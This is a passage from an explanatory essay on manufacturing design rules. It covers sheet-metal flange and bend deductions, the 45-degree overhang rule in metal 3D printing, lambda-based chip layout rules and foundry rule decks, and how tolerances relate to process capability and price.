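In SendCutSend's table, the minimum flange for every metal equals half the bend deduction plus an allowance that depends only on the die. The allowance is 6.5, 9.3, 15.7 or 29.2 mm for die openings of 12, 16, 25 or 40 mm respectively. Simple geometry gives results close to these values but doesn't match them. On the 12 mm die, the shop accepts aluminium flanges of 7.3 to 8.3 mm, although W/√2, where W is the die opening, gives 8.5 mm. The die's rounded shoulders, which meet the sheet a little further in, may account for some of the difference.

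The table also gives the depth of the relief notches, small cuts at the ends of a bend that stop the metal from tearing or bulging. For every metal, the depth is the bend radius plus the thickness plus 0.5 mm. The first two terms are the distance from the outside of the flange to the start of the curve, and the 0.5 mm is a safety margin. Emery gives the same formula for Ponoko, including the 0.5 mm, so the two firms may have a common source.

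Bend deductions are harder to calculate. De Havilland's formula matches SendCutSend's figure for the bracket to within a thousandth of an inch, but for 2.3 mm sheet it is off by 0.3 mm, which is more than Davis's whole tolerance. SendCutSend's K-factor falls from 0.48 in 2.0 mm aluminium to 0.37 in 2.3 mm aluminium with the same die width, and that change is too abrupt to be a property of the alloy. Shops also disagree about which metals have higher K-factors. OSH Cut gives about 0.40 for aluminium and 0.45 for steel, while SendCutSend gives 0.37 to 0.48 for aluminium and 0.32 to 0.40 for mild steel.

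Xometry's *How to Avoid an Out of Spec Angle Bend in Sheet Metal* calls the K-factor an empirical constant, specific to the material, thickness, radius and bending method. A shop can find it by cutting a strip of known length, bending it and measuring the legs. The total length of the legs minus the original length is the deduction, which the shop uses in the formula to calculate K. Any error in the shop's estimate of the radius also affects K, which may explain why the published values vary erratically. A shop that buys a new die has to repeat the test. Designers can avoid depending on these tests by sending a 3D model of the finished bracket instead of a flat outline, so that the fabricator unfolds the model using its own deduction.

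## The 45-degree overhang rule in metal 3D printing

A 3D printer needs no mould or cutter, so designers don't have to allow for draft or tool access. It has other limits, and the best known is the 45-degree rule for overhangs.

In laser powder-bed fusion, a common way to print metal, the machine spreads a layer of powder, usually 0.02 to 0.05 mm thick, over a build plate. A laser melts the powder wherever the part should be solid. The plate then drops by one layer, a blade or roller called the recoater spreads fresh powder on top, and the laser melts the next layer onto the last.

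A surface that faces downwards, such as the underside of a shelf, has only loose powder beneath it while it forms. The usual rule is that it needs supports if it slopes at less than about 45 degrees to the build plate, where 0 degrees is a flat ceiling and 90 degrees a vertical wall. Supports are metal struts that the machine prints with the part, and someone has to cut them off afterwards. The Fabricator's *Less support is a good thing when 3D printing* puts the limit for most metal printers at around 45 degrees. *Additive manufacturing in aluminium of a primary mirror for a CubeSat application* (2025) uses the same figure for a small satellite's mirror, but adds that the size of the overhang and the print settings matter too.

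### Heat and curling

Loose powder conducts heat about a hundredth as well as solid metal, according to *Research on the fabricating quality optimization of the overhanging surface* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2012). Heat therefore drains much more slowly from the melt pool, the small puddle of metal under the laser, when the pool sits over powder instead of solid metal. The pool grows and sinks into the powder, where grains stick to it and it hardens into rough lumps called dross.

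A simple calculation shows how this depends on the angle. Near the edge of an overhang, solid metal fills only the wedge between the flat top of the part and its sloping underside, and the angle of that wedge is the overhang angle θ. Suppose no heat escapes into the powder. If a laser of power P moves quickly along the edge at speed v, its heat spreads evenly through the wedge, so the peak temperature rise at a given distance from the edge is proportional to

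P / (vθ)

With the same settings, the edge of a 45-degree overhang heats up twice as much as the edge of a vertical wall, and the edge of a 30-degree overhang three times as much. Heating increases smoothly as the angle decreases, and the formula has no threshold, at 45 degrees or any other angle, where printing fails.

The edge also curls. Each new layer shrinks as it cools, but the metal underneath holds it back, so the layer pulls the edge of the overhang upwards. The recoater then leaves less powder on the raised edge, or none. Wang and colleagues describe how the curling worsens with each layer until the recoater hits the part, sometimes breaking the overhang off.

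If the overhang bends with a constant curvature κ, a tip that sticks out by a distance a rises by κa²/2. A rigid blade passes one layer thickness H above the last layer, so it hits the tip when

a > √(2H/κ)

This limit applies to length, not angle. Size also affects the curvature. When Wang and colleagues printed overhangs with laser passes 20 mm and 80 mm long, the longer passes built up more stress and caused worse warping.

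### Where an angle comes from

The layers form a staircase, and this does yield an angle. On a sloping underside, each layer sticks out beyond the one below by

S = H / tan θ

Wang and colleagues compare S with the laser spot's width, which was 70 µm (0.07 mm) on their machine. If S is wider than the spot, the beam falls entirely on powder when it reaches the edge. If S is less than half the spot's width, most of the beam falls on solid metal, and they call the angle reliable. The table applies both conditions to three layer thicknesses.

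| Layer thickness | Beam just reaches solid metal | Half the beam on solid metal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 µm | 16° | 30° |
| 35 µm | 27° | 45° |
| 50 µm | 36° | 55° |

For 35 µm layers, Wang and colleagues calculated a minimum angle of 27 degrees and a reliable angle of 45 degrees. They got the familiar 45 degrees only because their layers happened to be as thick as the laser spot's radius. Requiring half the beam to land on metal, rather than a third or two-thirds, is also a judgement.

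The 45-degree rule probably spread partly because it is convenient. The angle is easy to remember and draw, and each layer extends past the one below by exactly its own thickness. People who use desktop plastic printers learn a 45-degree rule too, although those machines lay down melted filament instead of fusing powder with a laser.

### Angles measured at different settings

Wang and colleagues printed small blocks of 316L stainless steel at angles from 50 down to 25 degrees, varying the laser's power and speed. The table combines their account with the summary in *Optimisation of downskin parameters to produce metallic parts* (Viale, Stavridis and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on downward-facing surfaces.

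| Laser power | Speed | Smallest angle that printed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| 150 W | 200 mm/s | Just over 45° (just over 40° in the review) |
| 150 W | 600 mm/s | About 30° |
| 150 W | 800 mm/s | 25° |
| 180 W | 200 mm/s | 45° |
| 180 W | Over 800 mm/s | 30° |

On one machine with one powder, changing only the laser's speed moved the overhang limit by 15 to 20 degrees. The full shift might be larger, because 25 degrees was the shallowest angle tested. But a shop can't keep raising the speed, since a laser that moves too fast doesn't melt the metal deeply enough to join one layer to the next.

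The wedge formula predicts that the smallest angle increases when the laser slows, but it overestimates the increase. Slowing the laser from 600 to 200 mm/s triples the energy per millimetre, which should triple the angle, but the angle rose by only about half. Wang and colleagues regard the results as confirming their calculated 27 and 45 degrees. The results support those values only weakly, because the staircase formula doesn't include speed and so can't explain why the slower laser needed the steeper angle.

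Charles, Elkaseer and colleagues (2021), in *Down-facing surfaces in laser powder bed fusion of Ti6Al4V*, provide a harder test of the staircase. They printed 432 titanium samples at 45, 35 and 25 degrees, in layers of 60 and 90 µm, on a machine made by 3D Systems, where two of them worked. At 25 degrees, these layers stick out 129 and 193 µm, respectively, past the layer below. The laser spot would have to be at least that wide to reach solid metal, which for the thicker layer is nearly three times the width of Wang's. The samples still printed, probably because the melt pool is wider than the beam and a strip of metal that lands wholly on powder can hang from the strip beside it.

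Charles and colleagues varied the power from 50 to 250 W and the speed from 200 to 1,500 mm/s near the underside, and kept the normal settings for the rest of each part. High energy gave a smooth surface but made the overhang too thick, because a large melt pool sank into the powder and hardened there. Low energy kept the thickness closer to the drawing but left the surface rough. For 45-degree surfaces, the best compromise was 30 to 50 joules per cubic millimetre. A shop that sells smooth parts and one that sells accurate parts could therefore choose different settings on the same machine and publish different minimum angles.

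Other measurements show no sudden change at 45 degrees. *Stability of a Melt Pool during 3D-Printing of an Unsupported Steel Component* (Skalon, Meier and colleagues, 2020) examines 316L steel blocks printed without supports at angles from 90 down to 40 degrees. Roughness increased as the angle fell, and at the higher of two laser powers it began to rise quickly between 70 and 60 degrees. The stronger laser moved faster, so both delivered the same energy per millimetre, which means that energy per millimetre alone doesn't determine the finish. Skalon and colleagues attribute much of the roughness to surface tension, which breaks a long, thin melt pool into beads, as it breaks a thin stream of water into drops.

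Contrary to what the 45-degree rule would suggest, *Contact-Free Support Structures for the Direct Metal Laser Melting Process* reports a longer drip of metal under a 45-degree surface (150 to 200 µm) than under a 30-degree surface (80 to 100 µm). These measurements come from a few cross-sections, which could easily miss the largest drips.

### Printing shallow surfaces without supports

Every round hole that lies horizontally breaks the 45-degree rule, because its roof is flat at the top. The last layer has to bridge a gap about 2√(dH) wide, where d is the hole's diameter and H is the layer thickness. With 30 µm layers, that is 0.35 mm for a 1 mm hole and about 1 mm for an 8 mm hole. *Effect of Geometry on Local Microstructure in Ti-6Al-4V*, published in 2025, describes titanium samples with unsupported holes in this size range. All the holes had rough roofs, but they kept their shape better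 at a laser power of 150 W than at 250 or 350 W, where the roofs sagged. *Manufacturing and Mechanical Behaviour of Scalmalloy® Lattice Structures*, also from 2025, reports that lowering the energy through faster scanning and wider spacing between passes reduced dross on an aluminium alloy.

A machine can also adjust the laser power during the build. *Layer-to-layer Closed-loop Switched Heating and Cooling Control* (2025) tested a controller that measures the part's temperature and lowers the power when the part gets too hot. The test shape was an upside-down pyramid, which overhangs on every side. The controller reached its lower power limit after 32 layers without supports, and after 82 layers with supports to carry heat away. Heat still built up, so at the limit the controller switched to a cooling mode.

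Velo3D, a Californian printer maker, changed the recoater as well as the laser control. The Fabricator's *Sapphire printer from Velo3D enables designs with overhangs lower than 10 degrees* describes a machine that monitors and adjusts the melt pool and spreads powder without touching the part. A slightly curled edge that would hit an ordinary blade can pass under this recoater, so the length limit derived above no longer applies in the same form.

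A single overhang angle can't describe even Velo3D's machine. The company's *The Innovators Guide to Metal AM* (2021) calls ten degrees "our lowest overhang", while its 2022 product brief advertises overhangs "down to zero degrees". Shape may explain the difference. Turbomachinery Magazine's *3D printing technology produces parts without support structures* says that a cone that widens as it rises needs no supports above 30 degrees, while one that narrows can go down to nearly zero. This may be because heat spreads outwards from a closing roof into a larger ring of metal.

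All these figures come from the company or from trade articles about its products. The experiments by Wang and Charles make a limit well below 45 degrees plausible, but neither tested Velo3D's machine or any angle below 25 degrees. According to the wedge formula, a 10-degree edge needs less than a quarter of the energy to heat up as much as a 45-degree edge, which leaves little room for error. Most shops still print supports, and *Optimization of Parameters of Block-Shaped Support Tooth Structure*, from April 2026, calls them indispensable.

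### A tendency without a threshold

The 45-degree rule depends on the shop. Even with the same metal and process, the smallest angle that prints without supports varies with the laser's speed, the layer thickness and the recoater. Part of this variation comes from equipment limits, because a shop whose recoater has a rigid blade can't ignore curling. The rest is closer to shop policy, since finding good settings for a 30-degree surface takes test prints, and a shop may prefer to charge for supports.

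The rule is still right that shallower surfaces are harder to print on every machine described here, even though the angle at which they fail differs. Charles and colleagues measured rougher surfaces at 25 degrees than at steeper angles, even with the best settings, and Velo3D tells customers that roughness depends on the surface's angle. Powder conducts heat badly in every shop, so this tendency is a process limit, while the 45-degree threshold is not. A student can learn the tendency without hearing about any particular machine, but a designer deciding whether a 35-degree surface needs supports has to find out about the machine and its settings.

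ISO/ASTM's *Additive manufacturing — Design* (2019), the international standard for the process, takes much the same position. It describes a flat overhang by its length and says that a short one can support itself. It gives no maximum length because the permissible value depends on the process, the material and the settings. ISO reviewed the standard in 2026 and kept it unchanged. The standard also compares lasers with electron beams, which melt powder that the machine already keeps close to its melting point. Parts made with electron beams have less internal stress, so they should curl less, but their smallest features are generally larger.

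Minimum wall thickness has fallen in a similar way. Older rules of thumb for laser machines set it at 0.6 to 0.9 mm, whereas Velo3D claims 0.15 mm for vertical walls. That is close to the physical minimum, because no wall can be thinner than a single strip of melted metal, which is roughly 0.1 mm wide for the 70 to 80 µm laser spots in the steel experiments. A wall that thin may also leak. Velo3D's guide appears to list 0.15 mm walls as leak-tight, but Turbomachinery Magazine says they are not and gives 0.325 mm as the leak-tight minimum. For a heat exchanger, where a thin wall has to keep two fluids apart, the designer would need a pressure test from the shop that will print it.

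## Chip layout rules written for every factory, and why factories went back to their own

The 45-degree rule gives one angle for metal printers with different lasers, settings and recoaters. In the late 1970s, Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox instead wrote the distances in their chip layout rules as multiples of a length whose value each factory would supply. Their textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), taught students to design chips without knowing who would make them.

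A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and shines light through a patterned plate, the mask. It washes away part of the film with a chemical developer, then etches the material underneath or adds impurities to it through the openings. The designer draws the pattern for each mask, mostly out of rectangles. This drawing is the layout, and layout rules set the smallest widths, gaps and overlaps allowed in it.

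### One length for every distance

The lines in a layer can come out wider or narrower than drawn, and the whole pattern can be slightly misaligned with the layer below. Lambda (λ) is an upper limit on each error. Lyon (1981), in *Simplified Design Rules for VLSI Layouts*, puts the worst combination of the two at 2λ. For example, if two features on different layers are each λ too wide, each has an edge λ/2 out of place, and a misalignment of λ brings the total to 2λ.

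Lyon, who also worked at Xerox, derived most of the spacing rules from two principles. If edges shift relative to each other by less than 2λ, the chip should still work. If they shift by less than 1λ, its performance should not suffer much. A slower chip is tolerable when the shift is close to 2λ, because that should happen rarely, only when several things go wrong together.

The minimum width of a wire follows from the first principle. Its two edges might move towards each other by almost 2λ, so a wire narrower than that could break. Separate wires need a gap of 2λ for the same reason, or they could merge.

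In the chips Lyon describes, a transistor forms where a line of polysilicon, a conducting form of silicon, crosses a strip that the factory dopes with impurities. The polysilicon shields the silicon directly beneath it from the doping, and the voltage on the line switches the current through that shielded part on and off. If the line stopped short of the strip's far edge, doped silicon would run around its end and the transistor could never switch off, so the overlap rule requires the polysilicon to extend 2λ beyond the strip.

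The second principle sets the border around a contact, a hole in the insulation through which metal reaches the layer below. The hole is 2λ square, and Lyon requires 1λ of conductor on every side of it, so the patch of conductor under each contact is 4λ across. All of the hole still lands on the conductor if it shifts sideways by 1λ, while a shift of 2λ makes half of it miss, which raises the resistance but leaves a connection.

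The two principles alone don't explain some of the other numbers. Neighbouring doped strips have to be 3λ apart because, at high voltage, the electrical effects of a strip spread well beyond its edges. Metal lines have to be 3λ wide and 3λ apart, partly because the factory lays the metal last, over a surface that earlier layers have left bumpy. Lyon says Mead and Conway also wanted to match "a typical level of conservativeness in the industry".

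Mead and Conway simplified one of their rules to make it easier for designers to remember. Some transistors need an extra dose of impurities over an area slightly larger than the transistor. According to the two principles, this area should extend 2λ past the transistor along the path of the current, where a shortfall could stop the transistor working, but only 1λ at the sides, where a shortfall would just add resistance. Mead and Conway instead set 1.5λ on all sides. Lyon thought this less cautious than their other rules and recommended 2λ.

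### What Lyon left out

The λ rules don't cover bonding pads, the metal squares where a machine attaches the wires that connect the chip to its package. Lyon gives a typical minimum of 100 µm across, with 100 µm between pads. A pad has to suit the wire and the bonding machine, and neither shrinks when the factory prints finer lines. A 100 µm pad is 125λ wide when λ is 0.8 µm and about 1,100λ wide when λ is 0.09 µm.

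Lyon also objected to rules that came from a company's history. Some factories advised designers not to run wires over parts of a circuit that store data as electric charge, because a changing voltage on the wire could disturb the charge. Lyon preferred to make the circuit more tolerant of noise and keep the freedom to place wires anywhere. He warned that at a firm that both designed and made chips, the layout group might reject a designer's idea because of rules "imposed due to past problems" between departments. Such a rule fails the change-of-shop test because another company would have had different problems.

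Lyon called the remaining rules "fab-line independent", meaning they didn't depend on a particular fabrication line. He limited this claim to a family of similar processes and told designers to avoid options that might prove temporary.

He also noticed a weakness. Factories kept changing their processes to pack memory and other common circuits more tightly without printing finer lines, and some of these changes required other distances to be larger. In a system with only one length, λ, a designer can allow for a larger distance only by increasing λ everywhere. If one rule needs 20% more room, the whole chip becomes 20% longer and wider, and its area grows by 44%.

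### One layout for several foundries

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. MOSIS, a service run from the University of Southern California, gave designers access to several foundries through one set of λ rules. According to the 2002 edition of the rules (MOSIS, 2002), the designer drew the chip in abstract layers and chose a process, and MOSIS translated the drawing into the layers and dimensions the foundry needed. The designer could often send the same design to another foundry later. The edition's list included processes from AMI, Agilent/HP and TSMC, with λ ranging from 0.80 µm to 0.09 µm.

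MOSIS had developed its original rules for processes with features of 1 to 3 µm. In finer processes, some distances did not shrink as fast as the rest, so MOSIS wrote a "submicron" version that used a smaller λ and set those distances to larger multiples of it. The table shows how this changed four distances in TSMC's 0.35 µm process, where λ fell from 0.25 to 0.20 µm.

| Minimum distance | Original rules | Submicron rules | Change at TSMC |
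|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon width | 2λ | 2λ | 0.50 to 0.40 µm |
| Polysilicon spacing | 2λ | 3λ | 0.50 to 0.60 µm |
| Spacing of the first metal layer | 2λ | 3λ | 0.50 to 0.60 µm |
| Well spacing | 9λ | 18λ | 2.25 to 3.60 µm |

The revision made transistors shorter but barely reduced the space needed for wiring. A polysilicon line and the gap beside it took up 1.00 µm under both versions, while a 3λ-wide metal line and its gap shrank from 1.25 to 1.20 µm. The change in metal spacing is also smaller than it looks, because an earlier MOSIS edition already set the normal spacing at 3λ and allowed 2λ only as a "tight metal" option between narrow wires.

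Wells, the large doped regions that hold one of the two kinds of transistor on a modern chip, are hard to move closer together. At the edge of a well there is a zone without free charge carriers, and current can leak between two wells if their zones meet. In the simplest case, the width of this zone is

w = √(2εV / qN)

where V is the voltage across the edge, N is the concentration of impurities, q is the charge of an electron and ε is a constant for silicon. With 10¹⁶ impurity atoms per cubic centimetre and a 5 V supply, w is about 0.86 µm. Reducing the supply to 3.3 V reduces w only to about 0.72 µm. The formula doesn't contain λ, so printing finer lines does nothing to narrow the zone.

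But this can't explain the whole increase in well spacing. For the same TSMC process, MOSIS accepted 2.25 µm under the original rules and required 3.60 µm under the new ones. Unless MOSIS adjusted the wells when it translated the older designs, TSMC did not need the extra space. The multiple of 18 probably also had to suit finer processes on the list, and at λ = 0.10 µm it gives 1.8 µm.

MOSIS later added a "deep" version of its rules for the 0.25 and 0.18 µm processes. It increased contact spacing from 3λ to 4λ and second-metal spacing by the same amount. For TSMC's 0.25 µm process, λ fell from 0.15 to 0.12 µm, so the contact spacing in micrometres hardly changed.

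Scaling by λ did not account for some differences between foundries. In 2002, AMI's 0.5 µm process allowed designers to stack one vertical connection, called a via, on top of another, while Agilent/HP's 0.5 µm process did not. HP also required every contact and via to be the same standard size, even in a logo. Designers who wanted TSMC's thick top metal had to consult TSMC's own rules. Pad dimensions stayed in micrometres, and the earlier edition says they are "not 'true' design rules" because they depend on the process.

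EDACafe's *CMOS Design Rules*, a textbook chapter, says that companies often kept two sets of rules, one in λ and one in micrometres. Multiplying every length by 0.7 could convert a layout for a 0.5 µm process to a 0.35 µm process, "at least in theory", but the pads would then be too small.

MOSIS acknowledged that a foundry's own rules might be better than portable ones for designers who wanted to use as little silicon as possible, control analogue circuits closely or make very large numbers of chips. If a foundry's rules saved a dollar of silicon per chip but required a million dollars of extra design work, a phone company making 50 million chips would save money by using them, but a university making 50 would be better off with the λ rules.

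### Errors that depend on the surroundings

The λ rules assume that an edge can move only a limited distance, whatever else is nearby, and that more space is always safer. Both assumptions failed as chips shrank.

Part of the problem is the wavelength of light. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits light into beams at different angles, and the sines of neighbouring angles differ by the wavelength divided by the pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The lens has to collect at least two beams to form an image of the lines. It accepts sines between −NA and +NA, where NA is its numerical aperture, so

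smallest pitch = wavelength / (2 × NA)

With 193 nm light and an NA of 1.35, about the highest for such lenses, the smallest pitch is 71 nm. Nowka's *Physical Design Challenges Beyond the 22nm Node* (2010) compares printing features under 20 nm with this light to painting 2 mm strokes with a one-inch brush.

Near this limit, the shape of a printed line depends on its neighbours. Wilson and Lammers (2005), in *Heavy rules hold back 90-nm yield*, report that anything on the mask within a few wavelengths can affect the line's shape. Three wavelengths of 193 nm light are about 0.6 µm. In the coarsest process on MOSIS's 2002 list, polysilicon lines were at least 1.6 µm apart, so that distance would not reach the next line. In a 90 nm process, with a pitch of roughly 0.25 µm, it covers two lines on either side.

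Factories can sharpen an image by tilting the light, but the best angle depends on the pitch, the distance from one line to the next. Moving two lines further apart can therefore make them print worse. From the 65 nm generation onwards, according to SemiWiki, rules for logic chips had to exclude some pitches.

Polishing introduced another exception. Factories flatten each layer with a pad and an abrasive liquid, which remove metal and insulation at different rates. This leaves wide metal lines slightly hollow and areas with a lot of metal at a different height from sparse ones, which also blurs the next layer. Nowka says the effect extends over millimetres. Designers once had two rules for wires, a minimum width and a minimum spacing, but now had four or more, including a maximum width. Many processes also limit how much metal density may vary, so designers fill empty areas with dummy shapes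 that carry no current.

Electric charge can damage a chip while the factory is still making it. Etching often uses an electrically charged gas, and exposed wires collect charge from it, like an antenna. If a wire connects to a transistor, the charge may escape through the transistor's thin insulation and weaken it. Let each unit of wire area collect a charge f. A wire of area A connected to a transistor gate of area G then forces a charge fA/G through each unit of gate area. If the insulation can survive a charge D, the layout must satisfy

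A / G < D / f

Shrinking the whole layout leaves A/G unchanged, but the rule still can't be expressed in λ because it concerns the total area of a wire rather than the distance between two edges. The limit also varies by factory, since f depends on the factory's etching equipment and D on the lifetime it promises. Ferguson's *The IC designers complete guide to design rule checking* mentions two remedies: a diode that drains the charge, and a detour through another metal layer, which keeps part of the wire disconnected during etching.

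Factories split a layer between two masks to print lines closer together than one exposure allows. Any two shapes that are too close for a single mask must go on different ones. If three shapes are all too close to one another for a single mask, two masks aren't enough, even if each gap would be allowed by itself. The same problem arises with any ring with an odd number of shapes, so a program may have to follow a long chain of shapes before it can approve one gap. Adding a third mask makes the three-shape layout legal but requires another exposure.

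Foundries can instead buy machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2018 that leading foundries had very different rules, partly because they had different plans for adopting EUV. Each foundry chooses which wavelength to use and how many masks, though wavelength limits them all.

### Counting the rules

Foundries now supply their rules as a rule deck, a program that checks a layout and marks every violation. Many foundries write their decks in the language used by Siemens' Calibre checker, but the rules in them are not standardized. *Semiconductor Engineering* says that decks for processes below 28 nm are unique to each foundry, which makes it hard to move a design between foundries.

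The big foundries show their newest rule manuals only to customers who sign confidentiality agreements, so public counts are rough. The full title of *Physical Verification in the Age of One Billion Transistors* (Electronic Design, 2006) includes "One Thousand Design Rules". *Design rules explode at new nodes* (Semiconductor Engineering) records a discussion among engineers from foundries, chip designers and software makers. Sources on recent processes include *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a December 2024 workshop, and Ferguson's *Design rule checking in today's integrated circuit design environment*.

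| Process | Number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Basic λ process with two metal layers | 37, plus 5 for pads | Counted from the earlier MOSIS edition, without alternatives and options |
| IBM, 90 nm, 2005 | More than 650, including 180 for the second metal layer | Wilson and Lammers |
| Chips of about 2006 | About 1,000 | Electronic Design |
| 28 nm | 500 to 1,000 added after launch, depending on the foundry | Semiconductor Engineering |
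| Advanced processes, mid-2020s | Thousands | Chen and colleagues |
| The same, counted as checks | Up to millions | Ferguson |

The jump from thousands to millions comes mostly from how the rules are counted, because a single rule can require many separate checks. Ferguson gives the number of rules as "thousands" in his other article. He works for Siemens, which sells software that speeds up the checking.

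More layers also mean more rules, even without new physics. Gianfagna (2026), in *How to Overcome the Advanced Node Physical Verification Bottleneck*, an article promoting a rival checker from Synopsys, says that the number of metal layers grew from 14 to 25 between the 7 nm and 2 nm generations. If every layer had the same list of rules, the number of metal rules would increase by 79%. Gianfagna also says that the number of required checks has quadrupled, but gives no starting figure.

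The 28 nm generation gives better evidence of the foundries' influence. Michael White of Mentor, then the maker of Calibre, told *Semiconductor Engineering* that checks had previously increased by 15 to 20% per generation. Starting from IBM's 650 rules at 90 nm, three such increases would give about 1,000 to 1,100 rules at 28 nm. The later additions were therefore between half as many and nearly as many as the original rules. Foundries at that generation used the same wavelength and similar materials, yet one might add twice as many rules as another. Those that added more may have had more trouble with their processes or tested fewer patterns before launch.

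### Physics, habit and bargaining

Most new rules start with a physical failure. Wilson and Lammers describe how a pattern that follows every existing rule fails on a real chip, engineers find the cause, and the foundry adds a rule against the pattern. A foundry therefore learns most about the patterns its own customers draw. According to White, even the rule decks for 65 nm processes kept growing for years after the processes launched.

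This way of adding rules also leaves old ones in place, and *Semiconductor Engineering* says that nobody is sure why some of them still exist. John Kibarian, head of the chip-analysis company PDF Solutions, gave the publication an example. From about the 130 nm generation, foundries recommended two vias instead of one wherever they would fit. If a via fails with probability p, and failures are independent, both fail with probability p², which is tiny. But failures can depend on the layout, and Kibarian's company found that a single via with plenty of metal around it sometimes failed less often than a pair. Nowka describes a similar conflict, in which a second via protects against a broken connection but makes the metal around it harder to print.

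Even after a direct physical test, a foundry has to choose where to set the limit. *Physical, Electrical, and Reliability Considerations for Copper BEOL Layout Design Rules* describes how engineers test how much current a metal line can carry before moving electrons wear it out. The line's lifetime depends on its width, temperature and current. The foundry has to decide how many years a chip should last and how hot it may get, so the current limit for car parts can be lower than the limit for toys made in the same factory.

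Business goals shape the rules before any testing begins. Singh (2011), of Intel, shows that the company starts defining its rules with a pitch target "set by density goals" and lessons from the previous generation. Intel's engineers then worked out which shapes could meet the target. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Restrictive design rules take two*, Brad McCredie of IBM says that designers and process engineers decided together each generation "who's better off taking the pain". A stricter rule makes the factory's work easier but uses more silicon or gives the designer less freedom.

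When the designer and the factory belong to different companies, they negotiate the layout rules. SemiWiki says that chip designers wanted rules that allowed fast, small chips, while foundries wanted rules that produced fewer faulty ones. *Semiconductor Engineering* says Apple and other large customers could once get rules changed, but that by 10 nm everyone worked from the same rule deck. But Chen and colleagues say customers can still negotiate many rules. Both accounts may be right if customers start with the same deck and then ask for different exceptions.

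Decks can also change while a customer is still designing. *SCALE* (2026) describes the layout of part of a chip designed for a process below 2 nm. The layout passed every check under one development version of the foundry's deck, but the same layout had numerous errors under the next version. The process may have changed between versions, or the foundry may just have learned more about it.

Density, charge and multiple-mask rules exist largely for physical reasons, but few of their thresholds are purely physical. Nobody can tell from the public figures what percentage of a rule deck is physics, partly because a single spacing rule can include an optical limit, a machine's alignment error and a safety margin.

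### What open design kits reveal

Since 2020, some foundries have published complete process design kits, which contain the rules, layers and component models that designers need for a particular process. Google and the American foundry SkyWater released the first widely used one, for a 130 nm process. These kits cover older technology, but they let outsiders see rules that used to be confidential.

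FOSS EDA Tools, a public collection of code, includes the change log of a SkyWater rule deck. In February 2021, an engineer reduced the minimum spacing for fuses from 3.295 to 2.75 µm. The same month, somebody added a rule about bonding pads and removed it six days later "per Pete and Sam". They may have had a good reason, but the log doesn't record it. Algeo found the same omission in machining handbooks.

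The kits also show how much space λ would waste. The *Precheck (Minimal) DRC rules* from IHP, a German research institute that makes chips, set a minimum width of 0.15 µm and a minimum spacing of 0.21 µm for the areas where transistors form. The MOSIS rules set both at 3λ. To satisfy IHP's spacing, λ would have to be 0.07 µm, which would make the narrowest area 0.21 µm wide, 40% wider than IHP requires.

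IHP uses this short list to reject unsuitable designs before manufacture. By default, the short check skips several groups of rules, including the charge rules. Other foundries also mix different kinds of requirements. GlobalFoundries' *Other miscellaneous DFM guidelines covered under Design rules*, for a 180 nm process, recommends as many spare vias as possible, the sort of advice Kibarian questioned. It also requires logos to obey the layout rules, because they sit in the chip area and a badly drawn one could affect the circuit. It adds that the foundry offers no marker to switch off the checks for logos.

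Some published rules are still unclear. *Rule2DRC* (2026) turned SkyWater's written rules into programming exercises and filtered for unambiguous ones, which left 310. A human designer can ask the foundry what a vague rule means, or see how the official deck treats a test shape.

For newer technology, universities use ASAP7, an academic kit that imitates a 7 nm process but isn't tied to any factory. Unlike Mead and Conway's rules, it gives fixed dimensions. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) mentions that certain widths in it must be whole multiples of 27 nm. Transistors of this generation are built from evenly spaced upright silicon fins, so a chip designer can use two fins or three but not two and a half. The widths come in steps because of this geometry, but the kit's designers chose 27 nm as the size of the step.

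*AutoDRI* (2026) compares an ASAP7-style set of rules with one modelled on commercial processes below 7 nm. In the commercial style, the factory prints the lowest metal layer as long lines and cuts them into pieces with additional masks. Rules about the spacing of the cuts replace two of the rules about the metal itself, so changing λ could not convert one set into the other. The software instead generated 41 small circuit blocks under each set of rules, and all passed the checks. A designer can therefore still move a circuit between factories, as Mead and Conway intended, but the software must redraw it for each one.

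## Tolerances and price

No machine makes two parts exactly the same size, so a drawing gives each important dimension a tolerance, the range within which the finished size may fall. Design guides tell designers to ask for no more accuracy than a part needs, to use standard sizes, and to expect a higher price when a tolerance is tighter than some threshold. The higher price of tight tolerances comes largely from statistics that work the same way in every shop, so this advice is less local than its concern with money suggests.

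### Process capability

Suppose a drawing asks for a shaft 25 mm in diameter, give or take 0.05 mm. Two shops turn a few hundred of these shafts, and in both the average comes out at exactly 25 mm. The diameters have a standard deviation σ of 0.008 mm in Shop A and 0.020 mm in Shop B. Quality engineers compare such shops with the capability index:

Cpk = (distance from the mean to the nearest limit) / 3σ

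The table gives each shop's index and the share of shafts outside the limits if the diameters follow a normal distribution. The last two rows show the effect of a badly set lathe that shifts the average diameter by 0.02 mm.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Cpk, centred | 2.1 | 0.83 |
| Shafts outside the limits | Fewer than 1 in a billion | 1 in 80 |
| Cpk, average off by 0.02 mm | 1.25 | 0.5 |
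| Shafts outside the limits | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 15 |

The actual defect rate will be higher than one in a billion, because a chipped tool or a dropped shaft is far more likely than that. Even so, Shop A, unlike Shop B, can stop measuring every shaft.

In a 1987 manual that Algeo quotes, Ford counted a process as capable if three standard deviations on either side of the average fit inside the tolerance, which means a Cpk of at least 1. By that standard, Shop A could promise ±0.024 mm and Shop B ±0.060 mm. Many customers now want a Cpk of 1.33, which widens the promises to ±0.032 and ±0.080 mm. The tolerance on a shop's website therefore depends on how much its sizes vary and on how much risk the shop chooses to accept.

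The index is also uncertain. If a shop measures 30 parts from a centred process and calculates an index of 1.33, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.7 because of sampling error alone.

### Heat, wear and skill

Some of the variation is physical. Metal expands when it warms, so a size needs a reference temperature. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *ISO System of Limits and Fits* (1993), which reprints the international standard ISO 286-1 of 1988, sets it at 20 °C. An aluminium part 100 mm long grows by 0.018 mm if it warms to 28 °C, more than a third of an allowance of 0.05 mm. A steel gauge at the same temperature grows about half as much, so a measurement made with it shows only about half of the part's growth. The expansion per degree is the same in every shop, but only some shops pay for air conditioning or let parts cool before measuring them.

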